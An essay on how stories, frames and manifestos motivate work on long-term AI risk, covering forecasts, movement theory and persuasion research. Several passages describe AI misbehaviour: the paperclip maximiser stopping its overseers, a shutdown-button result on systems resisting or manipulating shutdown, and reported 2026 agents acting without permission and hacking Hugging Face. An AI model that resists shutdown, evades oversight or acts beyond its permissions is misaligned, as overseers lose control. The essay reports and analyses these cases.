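# Narratives and Visions in Collective Work on Long-Term AI Risk

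## What motivating narratives are and why long-term AI risk calls for them

A motivating narrative is a story about a problem that gives people a reason to work on it together and to keep going when results are slow. Political movements, companies and research fields have such stories. In work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the stories are about machines that come to exceed human abilities and what people might do before that happens. Some end in human extinction and others in great prosperity, but in many the ending depends on what the audience does.

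The danger is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Much of the technical work on this risk concerns alignment. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

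People have come to work on long-term AI risk by several routes. Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal morally. On this view, extinction is especially bad because it prevents all later generations from existing. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them, and it was an early source of money and people for work on AI risk. The rationalist community formed around the online forum LessWrong, where its members worked out many of the arguments about AI risk. People can worry about AI without holding any of these views, since someone who expects the danger within their own lifetime needs no special concern for the far future.

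### Narrative, vision and frame

A narrative is an account with actors, a sequence of events and an outcome, told to make sense of a problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip story is probably the best-known one about AI. Somebody tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it could make more by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. It also has a reason to stop its overseers from interfering, because they might reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

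Bostrom also presented the same material as an argument. His orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that the same means, such as resources and continued operation, would be useful to systems with very different goals. If both are true, a highly capable system with a carelessly chosen goal is dangerous whatever the goal is. A critic can examine an argument like this premise by premise. Burden et al. question the assumption that a superintelligent system would act to maximise the expected value of some fixed measure, since human beings do not obviously behave that way. The paperclip story relies on the same assumption without stating it, so a listener can accept the assumption without noticing it.

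A vision is a picture of a future state that people work towards or try to prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed one called "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI carries out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agree. He intended it as a design philosophy, and did not settle how much agreement it would require or set a date for achieving it.

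Unlike a vision, a forecast needs a date or a probability, and an event defined well enough that other people can score it afterwards. The two are easy to confuse. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, but the report gives no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), asks how anyone could grade the prediction a year later. Benaich normally grades his own predictions, and he marked two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Without a definition, "AGI 2027" is closer to a vision than a forecast, even though it names a year.

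A frame is a shared interpretation of what is wrong, who or what is responsible and what should be done. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic where people from the AI world talked about slowing the technology down. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, called safety an engineering problem and thought better cybersecurity would help a lot. Matthew Khoriaty compared AI companies to people who manage dangerous animals, and wanted heavy regulation and legal liability. Elliot Callender, a protest organiser, wanted a complete stop. All three thought AI was dangerous but blamed different things, and each remedy follows fairly directly from what its proponent blamed.

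### The AI safety field and its size

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, policy workers, funders and organisers who work to reduce severe risks from AI, though people dispute whether it should be limited to severe risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems should count as AI safety, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They show that people in the field often speak as though it dealt only with catastrophic risks from future systems. How the field is defined affects whose work gets funded and whom politicians consult.

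Estimates of the field's size depend on where that boundary is drawn. By a 2025 count, organisations working on AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. A comparable estimate for 2022 was 400. Such counts omit people who do safety research elsewhere and include some staff at broad institutes who mostly do other work.

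Estimates of safety staff inside the AI companies are no more certain. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people in safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Three of the companies called the estimate too low but declined to give their own. Glass.ai found 119 people at Anthropic, compared with the 40 technical safety staff assumed in the 2025 count of organisations.

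In the venues that *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers, AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Growth sped up most between 2023 and 2024. The field is therefore young as well as small, and most people in it joined too recently for anyone to know whether they will stay.

### Why the effort is hard to sustain

Protection from an existential catastrophe would reach everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and the temptation to enjoy it while others do the work is called the free-rider problem. Suppose that one person's career lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million. With about eight billion people alive, that saves 80 lives on average, before counting anyone not yet born, but it adds almost nothing to that person's own safety. Callender told Marketplace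 that he now crosses the road in front of oncoming cars, because saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance that a car will hit him. By that reckoning, the added safety from the whole career would be worth less than ten seconds to him.

Individuals, meanwhile, bear the costs. Khoriaty had recently turned down a job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year and taken a fellowship with the AI safety nonprofit Pivotal for a third of the pay. Asked why, he said that the world was at risk and that he wanted to reduce the risk. His answer is already a small narrative in which he has a part. But he is a single case, and a reporter at a picnic for people worried about AI will meet those who accepted the pay cut rather than those who weighed the same choice and took the higher salary.

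Companies face the same problem with more money at stake. A firm that slows down to be safer bears all of the lost revenue but shares the benefit with its rivals. This might help explain the ratio that Glass.ai found, but the companies dispute that ratio, so it is not proof of the explanation.

If research prevents an AI catastrophe, the world will look to the people living in it much like one in which AI was never so dangerous. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in four should expect that they will probably reach old age without finding out which of these two worlds they live in. Unlike a surgeon, who can point to patients who recovered, a safety researcher won't be able to point to anyone the work saved, and will probably have critics who say the alarm was false all along.

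Feedback on the work comes late, if at all, though researchers do get answers to intermediate questions. For example, Burden et al. describe a result by Nate Soares and colleagues about an AI system with a shutdown button. If the system's goals give shutdown too little value, it has a reason to resist, and if they give shutdown too much, it has a reason to make its overseers press the button. A system exactly indifferent between being shut down and continuing to run has an incentive to take large risks. The result improves our understanding of the problem, but no one can tell from it how much safer the world has become.

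Feedback on strategy is slower still. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. The institute later shifted from building AI to working on the safety problems that advanced AI would pose, and Yudkowsky has since judged most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

A narrative can, in principle, make up for some of this. It can give people a part that feels larger than one in 100 million, describe the catastrophe vividly enough that its absence counts as an achievement, and supply intermediate events by which people can tell whether things are going well. Whether narratives have these effects is an empirical question. Salaries, friendships and interesting problems also keep people working, and nothing in the structure of long-term AI risk shows that narratives matter more.

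### How long is "long-term"?

The phrase "long-term AI risk" once suggested that the harm was decades away. Forecasts made in 2026 range from months to 25 years, so the phrase now describes how long the damage would last better than how soon it might come.

At the fast end of forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group's most bullish member had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

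They made the change mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

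Other readers of the same report disagreed with them in both directions. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, estimates the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

The slow end of the forecasts comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its median date for AGI is 2050, according to Lee. Definitions explain part of the gap. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at the great majority of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human, whereas a superhuman AI researcher need only excel at one profession. LEAP also surveyed its panel in April and May, months before the METR report.

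In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Most groups underestimated it, especially superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting), while company leaders overestimated it only slightly. This is a good reason to give the slowest forecasts less weight.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that the fast forecasts extrapolate from tidy benchmark tasks. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks, and that at OpenAI the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, the company the METR report is based on, so the two sides are partly looking at different companies.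 2027 remains a serious possibility but is far from settled.

The wide range of AGI forecasts makes it harder for people to decide what to do with their lives. Gunasekaran told Marketplace that she was questioning her plans for a PhD. Giving them up would look sensible if AGI comes in 2028 but rash if it comes in 2050. Zvi rejects plans that would take too long if the crucial events come in 2027, as well as plans that would fail if they come later. A narrative that keeps people committed to the work would also have to hold up under both short and long timelines.

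Events in the summer of 2026 made the risk seem closer to the general public too. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had accessed the internet without permission and taken unapproved actions. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the open-source AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The incidents gave the field some of the feedback it had lacked, although people drew different lessons from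 it. At the picnic Gunasekaran cited the hacking as a reason to take time and understand present systems, while Callender expected a superhuman system to break out once and leave no second chance.

### A short chronology

Speculation about machines that design their own successors is older than any organised work on the subject. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and an essay by Vernor Vinge in 1993 popularised the word "singularity" for what might follow. The main texts and events since then are these:

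- 2000: Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, which in 2012 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- 2005: Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to humanity's future.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* collected the arguments of the period, and the attention it drew, together with advances in machine learning, became what Burden et al. call "a rallying cry for research talent and funding".
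- March 2023: an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
- May 2023: a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- June 2023: the investor Marc Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World" offered the opposite vision.
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series "Situational Awareness" presented superintelligence as a race that the United States had to win.
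- October 2024: the essay "Machines of Loving Grace", by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, described the good that powerful AI could do.
- April 2025: the scenario "AI 2027" told a dated story of how automated AI research could lead to superintelligence.
- September 2026: Coxon resigned, and Amodei and other chief executives called for slower development.
- November 2026: Lifland and colleagues urged an industry-wide pause, with an international agreement to follow.

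## How a shared frame defines the problem and tells people what to do

The three people at the San Francisco picnic agreed that AI was dangerous but did not agree on a remedy. Sociologists who study protest movements use the idea of a frame, from a 1974 book by Erving Goffman, to explain how people get from a shared worry to shared action.

One fact can fit opposite frames. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and nearly 1.4 million Twitter posts about AI and related technology, and found that one recurring topic was the specialised chips that AI systems run on. An entrepreneur can present these chips as the engine of a new industrial revolution, while a critic can present them as a reason to fear uncontrolled AI or environmental damage.

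### The three framing tasks

A movement has to explain what is wrong and who or what is to blame, propose a remedy and a plan for achieving it, and give people a reason to take part rather than merely agree. In their research review *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) call these tasks diagnostic, prognostic and motivational framing.

Benford studied the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, where activists gave four main kinds of reason for taking part. They argued that the threat was severe, that it was urgent, that action could work, and that taking part was a duty.

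People who agree on a problem may still disagree about what to blame for it. The peace groups all feared nuclear war, but they argued over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated international order or the superpowers. A group's diagnosis tends to limit which remedies look reasonable, as it did at the picnic.

### When one of the tasks is missing

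People who don't know whom to hold responsible find it hard to direct their efforts. Bert Klandermans and colleagues found this among farmers in the Netherlands and Spain whom organisers were trying to mobilise. The Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their situation but directed their anger at their own government or at politics in general.

Something similar happened on an AI ethics committee at a large international organisation, according to a former member whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed. The members could not find a way to treat an AI as a moral agent and were unwilling to put forward any standard. They reached a stalemate and walked away.

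A diagnosis without a remedy may be worse, because it frightens people without giving them anything to do. The nearest evidence again comes from nuclear disarmament, where stressing how severe and urgent the threat was left activists feeling less able to affect it. The movement did have remedies, which suggests that people must also believe a remedy is achievable. The activists compensated by appealing to duty, which does not depend on expecting to win. This finding is about one movement, not people who work on AI, and Benford and Snow say that researchers still need to establish when each kind of reason works.

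There is some evidence that clear framing helps movements get results. Cress and Snow examined 15 organisations of homeless people in eight US cities and found six combinations of conditions that led to some kind of success. A well-developed diagnosis or remedy appeared in more of these combinations than any other condition, including organisation, tactics and political circumstances, none of which appeared in more than three. But the sample is small, and an organisation that is already winning may find it easier to state clearly what it wants.

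People can also see a problem without having any reason to think it is theirs. Anthis and colleagues held 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Most agreed AI was already having large effects on society. When they accepted that there were trade-offs, for example between accuracy and fairness, they consistently thought other people and institutions should make them. Even a participant with a senior job in AI policy saw his role as informing the people who would decide. There was at least one exception, a man who blocked a government project to automate scholarship decisions even though his own company would have got the work. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn events on AI, so they came from the wider industry rather than the AI safety field.

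### How movements win new audiences

*Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) describes four ways movements connect their frame with the views of people they hope to attract.

Bridging links two compatible but previously unconnected frames. In September 2026 the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same conference in Washington to demand restrictions on AI, government oversight and corporate accountability. Texas Public Radio reports that Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, whereas Bannon wanted slower development and no Chinese access to American AI technology. They had bridged their diagnoses but not their remedies, since Sanders's treaty would need cooperation from China, which Bannon proposed to cut off.

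Amplification strengthens a belief or value that the audience already holds. When Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, listeners needed no theory of superintelligence to follow him, because most people already object to a company that risks their lives without asking.

Extension means taking up concerns outside the movement's original purpose because potential supporters care about them. A group worried about extinction would extend its frame by also campaigning on job losses and child safety, which trouble many on the populist right. Benford and Snow warn that extension has led to quarrels within movements over ideological purity, efficiency and territory, and people in AI safety disagree about whether a broad coalition is worth such quarrels.

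Transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one, and it is probably the hardest of the four. Edward, one of the professionals interviewed, described AI as a collection of methods with no moral component, which a government could use to track dissidents and a biologist could use to count whales. If he is right, all the danger comes from its users. A warning about what an AI might do on its own will make little sense to him until he changes his mind about what AI is.

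Whether a frame persuades people depends partly on who presents it. Peace groups in the 1980s had former defence insiders such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg speak at their events because insiders were more credible. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google and then warned about the technology he had helped create, lends AI safety similar credibility. Audiences also compare speakers' claims with their actions, which is awkward for company heads who warn of extinction while building more powerful systems. Finally, a frame has to fit people's own experience, and warnings about AI agents did not easily do so until such agents began breaking into computer systems.

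Snow and colleagues went further and held that some form of frame alignment is necessary for taking part in a movement. This is hard to test, because the claim becomes true by definition if researchers judge how well a frame resonated by whether people joined. Benford and Snow admit that accounts of framing contests are often circular in this way. Benford (1997) called for more systematic empirical studies, and few researchers have examined framing that failed. One study of the American civil rights movement found that control of funding, favour with political elites and the repression of rival organisations did more than cultural appeal to make its "rights" frame prevail.

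### Three texts taken apart

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, a single sentence of 22 words. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The signatories' frame is very incomplete by the standard of the three framing tasks. They named a danger but no cause, so a person could sign while believing that the threat came from terrorists, careless companies or machines with goals of their own. They also proposed no policy and gave the reader nothing to do.

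It was incomplete on purpose, though. The Center said it wanted to open up discussion and make it widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A list of respected names helps a researcher who is afraid of looking foolish for raising the subject more than a detailed policy would, and fewer people would have signed a detailed policy. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is a case of amplification, because governments already accept a duty to prevent both. The drawback of such wide agreement was that signatories could later support opposite policies without contradicting the statement.

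*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is close to the opposite case. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put most of the frame into the title. The word "anyone" is meant to rule out the reply that a more responsible company or country should build superintelligence first. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and so cannot reliably choose what the systems will want. They propose an international halt, with monitoring of the advanced chips that training requires. They address politicians and journalists separately, and ask ordinary readers to contact their representatives, talk about the danger and join lawful protests.

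Each reader has only a small part in the book's enormous remedy, so the book runs the risk that Benford saw among the disarmament activists. Yudkowsky and Soares try to reduce that risk by pointing out that humanity has so far avoided nuclear war, which many people once thought inevitable.

Critics who put present harms first define the problem differently. AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich that investigates how automated systems affect people. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that talk of hypothetical superintelligence draws attention away from systems that already need governing. It calls for assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights, investigations of issues such as data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI, and a say for the communities affected.

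| Text | The problem | The remedy | The reader's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement (2023) | AI could cause human extinction; no cause given | Make the risk a global priority; no policy given | None, beyond taking the risk seriously |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Developers cannot control the goals of a superintelligence, whoever builds it | An international halt, with monitoring of chips | Contact representatives, talk about the danger, protest lawfully |
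| Loi and colleagues | Companies and governments deploy powerful AI without enough accountability, while speculation absorbs attention | Rights assessments, investigations and democratic participation | Mostly implied: take part through parliaments, workplaces and communities |

Only Yudkowsky and Soares give ordinary readers specific things to do. Loi and colleagues mainly describe what AlgorithmWatch itself does, which is natural in a position paper but leaves sympathetic readers with little to do themselves.

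### Reading rival manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three rival groups more systematically. They treated each group's outlook as a sociotechnical imaginary, a term from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff for a collectively held, institutionally supported vision of a desirable future reached through technology. They chose one manifesto-like text for each group, looking for authors with a prominent place in their own community:

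- "The Problem" (2025), by MIRI, for people concerned with existential risk.
- "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), by Marc Andreessen, for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.
- "Research Philosophy" (2022), by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), for critical scholars who stress present harms.

For each text, they asked what future its authors hoped for or feared, who would gain or lose and by what values, how AI fitted into the wider course of science, and how much people could still influence the outcome.

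MIRI puts survival first, complains that AI laboratories do not take the problem seriously, and wants a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. Andreessen believes more technology can solve any material problem, and he treats regulators and sceptics as obstacles to the entrepreneurs who build things. DAIR's researchers want technology to serve the needs of communities rather than markets. They think research participants should be paid and that refusing to build something can be the right decision.

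Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three groups share a kind of determinism. Each presents the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its solution. MIRI expects disaster unless AI development halts, Andreessen expects stagnation if governments interfere with markets, and DAIR's researchers expect AI to deepen inequality unless communities gain power over it. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that such thinking narrows the range of policies governments consider.

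"Determinism" may not be the right word. The claim that something will happen unless people act is conditional, and almost any call to action takes that form. The three framing tasks more or less require it, because a movement has to describe a danger, propose a way out and insist that people's choices matter. Researchers who select manifestos should therefore expect to find this pattern whatever the groups believe. The charge of determinism has more force where an author allows only one way out, as MIRI does with a global halt.

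The choice of texts also limits the comparison. Andreessen is one investor, and many people who want fast progress in AI would not sign his manifesto. DAIR's text is about how to conduct research, so Oldenburg and Papyshev had to infer much of DAIR's view of AI's future. People also write manifestos to rally supporters, and leave out doubts they would admit in conversation. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their work as a snapshot, not a full survey of positions.

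They also see deterministic assumptions in policy, for example in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance. But they did not investigate how ideas from manifestos reach officials, which they say would take interviews with the people involved, so the resemblance does not show that the manifestos influenced the law.

### From "friendly AI" to "safety"

A field's name is a short frame, and this field has changed its name several times. In "Creating Friendly AI" (2001), Yudkowsky used "friendly" to mean that an AI's goals would lead it to benefit people. The term suited readers comfortable with speculation about distant technology, but outsiders could easily take it to mean a polite machine, and it sounded like science fiction to many academics.

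"Alignment" began to replace it around 2014, when Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was writing about "value alignment" and MIRI adopted similar language for its research agenda. The new word sounded like a technical property that engineers could work on and, unlike the old one, did not imply benevolence. Under the definition in Burden et al., an AI can be aligned with a single company, and such an AI could be dangerous to everyone else. By 2022 OpenAI was using the word for training language models to follow users' instructions. Many engineers who had never thought much about extinction thus became alignment researchers, which annoyed some of those who had thought about it.

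The term "AI safety" became more accepted among machine learning researchers with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. They discussed practical accidents, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. A researcher could work on these problems without any opinion about superintelligence. But "safety" is an everyday word, and people who work on bias or privacy have a fair claim to it too, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue. Some of those most worried about extinction responded with the half-joking label "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is unambiguous but hard to use in formal documents such as grant applications.

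Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name a few months later. "Security" fits a government's interest in crime and national defence better than "safety" does, but it fits concerns about fairness less well.

Opponents and journalists now choose many of the labels for people who warn about AI risk. Texas Public Radio uses "safetyists" for researchers and advocates who warn of catastrophe, and notes that other factions insult them as "doomers". It places Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of "AI 2027", among the safetyists but Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, although both are best known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. The effective altruist label has become a political liability in Washington. After Coxon's resignation, the Defense Department called for "Americanism,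 not effective altruism" in a post.

People can mostly only infer the effects of these labels from who joined and who complained. AI improved enormously over the same years, and many researchers would probably have taken up the subject under any name.

### AlgorithmWatch's objection and the reply

Loi and colleagues object to organising policy around superintelligence and direct much of their criticism at longtermism and effective altruism, but they do not dismiss long-term risk.

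They argue that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable turn speculation into a starting assumption. Governments then ask how to align the coming machines, when they should be asking what kinds of AI their citizens want and who should build them. This criticism is fair to make of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom they quote as confident that his company knows how to build AGI, but it fits poorly with Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to prevent superintelligence and evidently think this is possible.

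Loi and colleagues also object to false precision. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live gives a result that outweighs any harm to people alive today. But the 1% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, not a frequency measured over repeated events like coin tosses. They suspect that such calculations also neglect slower routes to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against any serious threat, though they acknowledge that this needs empirical research.

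A defender can make the case without counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing eight billion living people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which is reason enough for a government to act. Using personal judgements of probability is also legitimate, since decision theorists have long had methods for doing so and nobody can observe the frequency of an unprecedented event. The point about democracy is good, but it also gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about institutions, because a treaty to halt AI would need governments capable of keeping it.

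Loi and colleagues also think that the calculations only look neutral. They can easily include extinction but not human dignity, so they rule out a rights-based approach before anyone has debated its merits. This objection still largely holds when a government must divide its money between preventing a small chance of extinction and preventing rights violations that are certain to happen this year, because many people reject the idea that a large enough benefit can outweigh a basic right. Replying that killing everyone would violate everyone's rights does not settle how to divide the money.

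Loi and colleagues add that concern about extinction is convenient for AI companies, which can present themselves as responsible without giving up any profit, and some critics even call the warnings marketing. This criticism fits the 2023 statement, which cost its signatories nothing, but not a proposal to halt development, which would take away most of the companies' future business. As evidence of influence, they mention a fellow whom an effective altruist funder's programme placed in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access to a policymaker but does not show an effect on policy. They also do not measure the supposed distraction from present harms, which other researchers have tested by experiment.

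People still disagree about how much governments can learn from experience. Oldenburg and Papyshev want them to study the harms that AI actually causes and revise the rules in response, as American nuclear regulators did after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. People who fear superintelligence answer that the first catastrophe might leave nobody to revise the rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this difference from nuclear power and reply that most AI failures so far have been observable and correctable, but they leave open whether the comparison holds. Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face, since it was a present harm that a particular company could be held responsible for and also a case of agents acting outside human control.

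## How stories bring people into the field

Joining the AI safety field can mean learning a new subject, moving to a new city and taking a smaller salary. Some people who made that change trace their decision to something they read, occasionally a work of fiction. Psychologists have good evidence that stories can shift people's beliefs a little, but there is much less evidence that stories lead people to change careers.

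### What happens to an absorbed reader

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". The idea comes from Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and comes back slightly changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, turned the comparison into a theory of persuasion they could test by experiment.

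The reader's attention first narrows to the events of the story. An absorbed reader may not notice somebody entering the room, and is less able to recall facts that contradict the story. Picturing the people and places makes the events feel more like personal experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. The reader also comes to care about the characters, and may identify with one of them, temporarily adopting that character's perspective and goals. A reader in this state is less inclined to stop and argue, and so comes away with beliefs that the author implied but never defended.

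Later research, described in *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), has changed this picture. Attention rises and falls during a story and is strongest at moments of suspense. People absorbed in a story also stay partly connected to the real world. In one study, those who were more absorbed thought more about themselves and the real world. Few researchers have tested the role of imagery directly.

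Green and Brock's main story was "Murder at the Mall", a true account in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Undergraduates read it, answered questions about beliefs that the story implied, and rated how absorbed they had been. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed half thought such violence was more likely than the less absorbed half did. Another experiment, with 274 students, repeated this result, and the more absorbed readers also thought the world less just. Most of the students' answers were much the same whether Green and Brock had presented the story as journalism or as fiction, which is important for fables because readers know they are fiction.

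Green and Brock tested whether absorption weakens criticism by asking 69 students to go back through the story and circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The less absorbed readers circled about ten on average and the more absorbed readers about four. The result fits the theory, but it would also fit if noticing implausible details kept readers from becoming absorbed.

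The fourth experiment was the only one in which Green and Brock managed to change how absorbed people were. The students read about a boy and his dog who are starving on an ice floe and refuse to harm each other. Some simply read the story, while others had to look for words too difficult for a ten-year-old. Those who searched for words were less absorbed and agreed less with the story's values of loyalty and friendship, scoring 4.65 on a seven-point scale against 4.86 for the ordinary readers. Students who had not read the story scored 4.50. Absorption therefore seems to have caused some of the change in values, but the two groups of readers differed by only about a fifth of a point. That difference was no longer statistically significant when Green and Brock allowed for how well the students remembered the story, though it remained significant in a second check on comprehension.

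### How large the effects are

Researchers often report such effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A meta-analysis of 76 articles, which Green and Appel rely on, found that absorption in a story had a correlation of 0.57 with feelings that fit the story, 0.44 with attitudes, 0.31 with intentions and 0.26 with beliefs. More absorbed people also tended to have fewer critical thoughts (−0.20).

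These figures compare more absorbed readers with less absorbed ones, and some of the difference between them probably existed before they began reading. The same meta-analysis found that people already familiar with a topic become more absorbed in stories about it. Registered organ donors, for example, were more absorbed in stories about organ donation than other people. Green and Brock found that earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed readers became, but their study was small, with 50 students and one story.

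Simply encountering a story has a smaller effect. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* reports correlations of 0.17 for beliefs and intentions, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.23 for behaviour. A correlation of 0.17 means that exposure to a story accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's beliefs. The figure for behaviour comes from only five studies with 978 participants. Shen, Sheer and Li pooled 25 studies in *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* and found an average correlation of only 0.063, with no significant effect for stories in print.

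Stories do not clearly persuade better than numbers. Xu (2023) pooled 50 studies that compared the two directly and found no significant difference. One set of experiments that Green and Appel discuss suggests that stories reduce people's attention to arguments. This helps someone with weak arguments, but someone with strong ones may do better to present the facts plainly. Anyone who thinks the case for AI risk is strong therefore has some reason to lead with the arguments rather than a story, especially when talking to engineers.

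None of this research is about choosing a career. Most of the studies measured opinions soon after the story, and Green and Brock's participants were students earning course credit. Perhaps the closest result to a lasting personal decision comes from a trial of videos in which people described giving up smoking. Two weeks later, viewers who had been more absorbed in the videos were more likely to report having tried to quit. But smokers usually know already that they ought to quit, whereas a biologist who moves into AI safety has to accept an unfamiliar argument, learn machine learning and find someone to pay for the work.

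### Two fables and a novel

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about a flock of sparrows. Tired of building nests, they imagine having an owl as a servant and protector, and most of them fly off to find an owl's egg. A one-eyed sparrow named Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first work out how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg is difficult enough and that taming can wait. Scronkfinkle stays behind with two or three others to work on the problem, which is very hard without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

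A reader who sides with Scronkfinkle feels responsible for preparation. The sparrows who stay behind try only to solve the technical problem before the others return, and do not try to stop the search. The field's early researchers saw their own position in much the same way. The fable has no role for a sparrow who persuades the flock to turn back, which is what people campaigning for a pause now want to do.

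Bostrom's other well-known fable, "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), is about ageing. A dragon demands thousands of human lives every day. People are so used to it that they run railways to deliver the victims, and their wise men explain why the arrangement is natural. Scientists eventually build a missile that kills the dragon, and the king realises with grief that they could have started building it years earlier.

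Readers of this fable learn to treat a familiar mass of deaths as an emergency and to count the lives lost with each day of delay. The first habit carries over easily to extinction, which most people also find too large or too strange to feel strongly about. The second can instead support moving faster, since the king's mistake is to wait, unlike the sparrows, who hurry. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure most diseases can cite the fable against anyone who proposes a pause.

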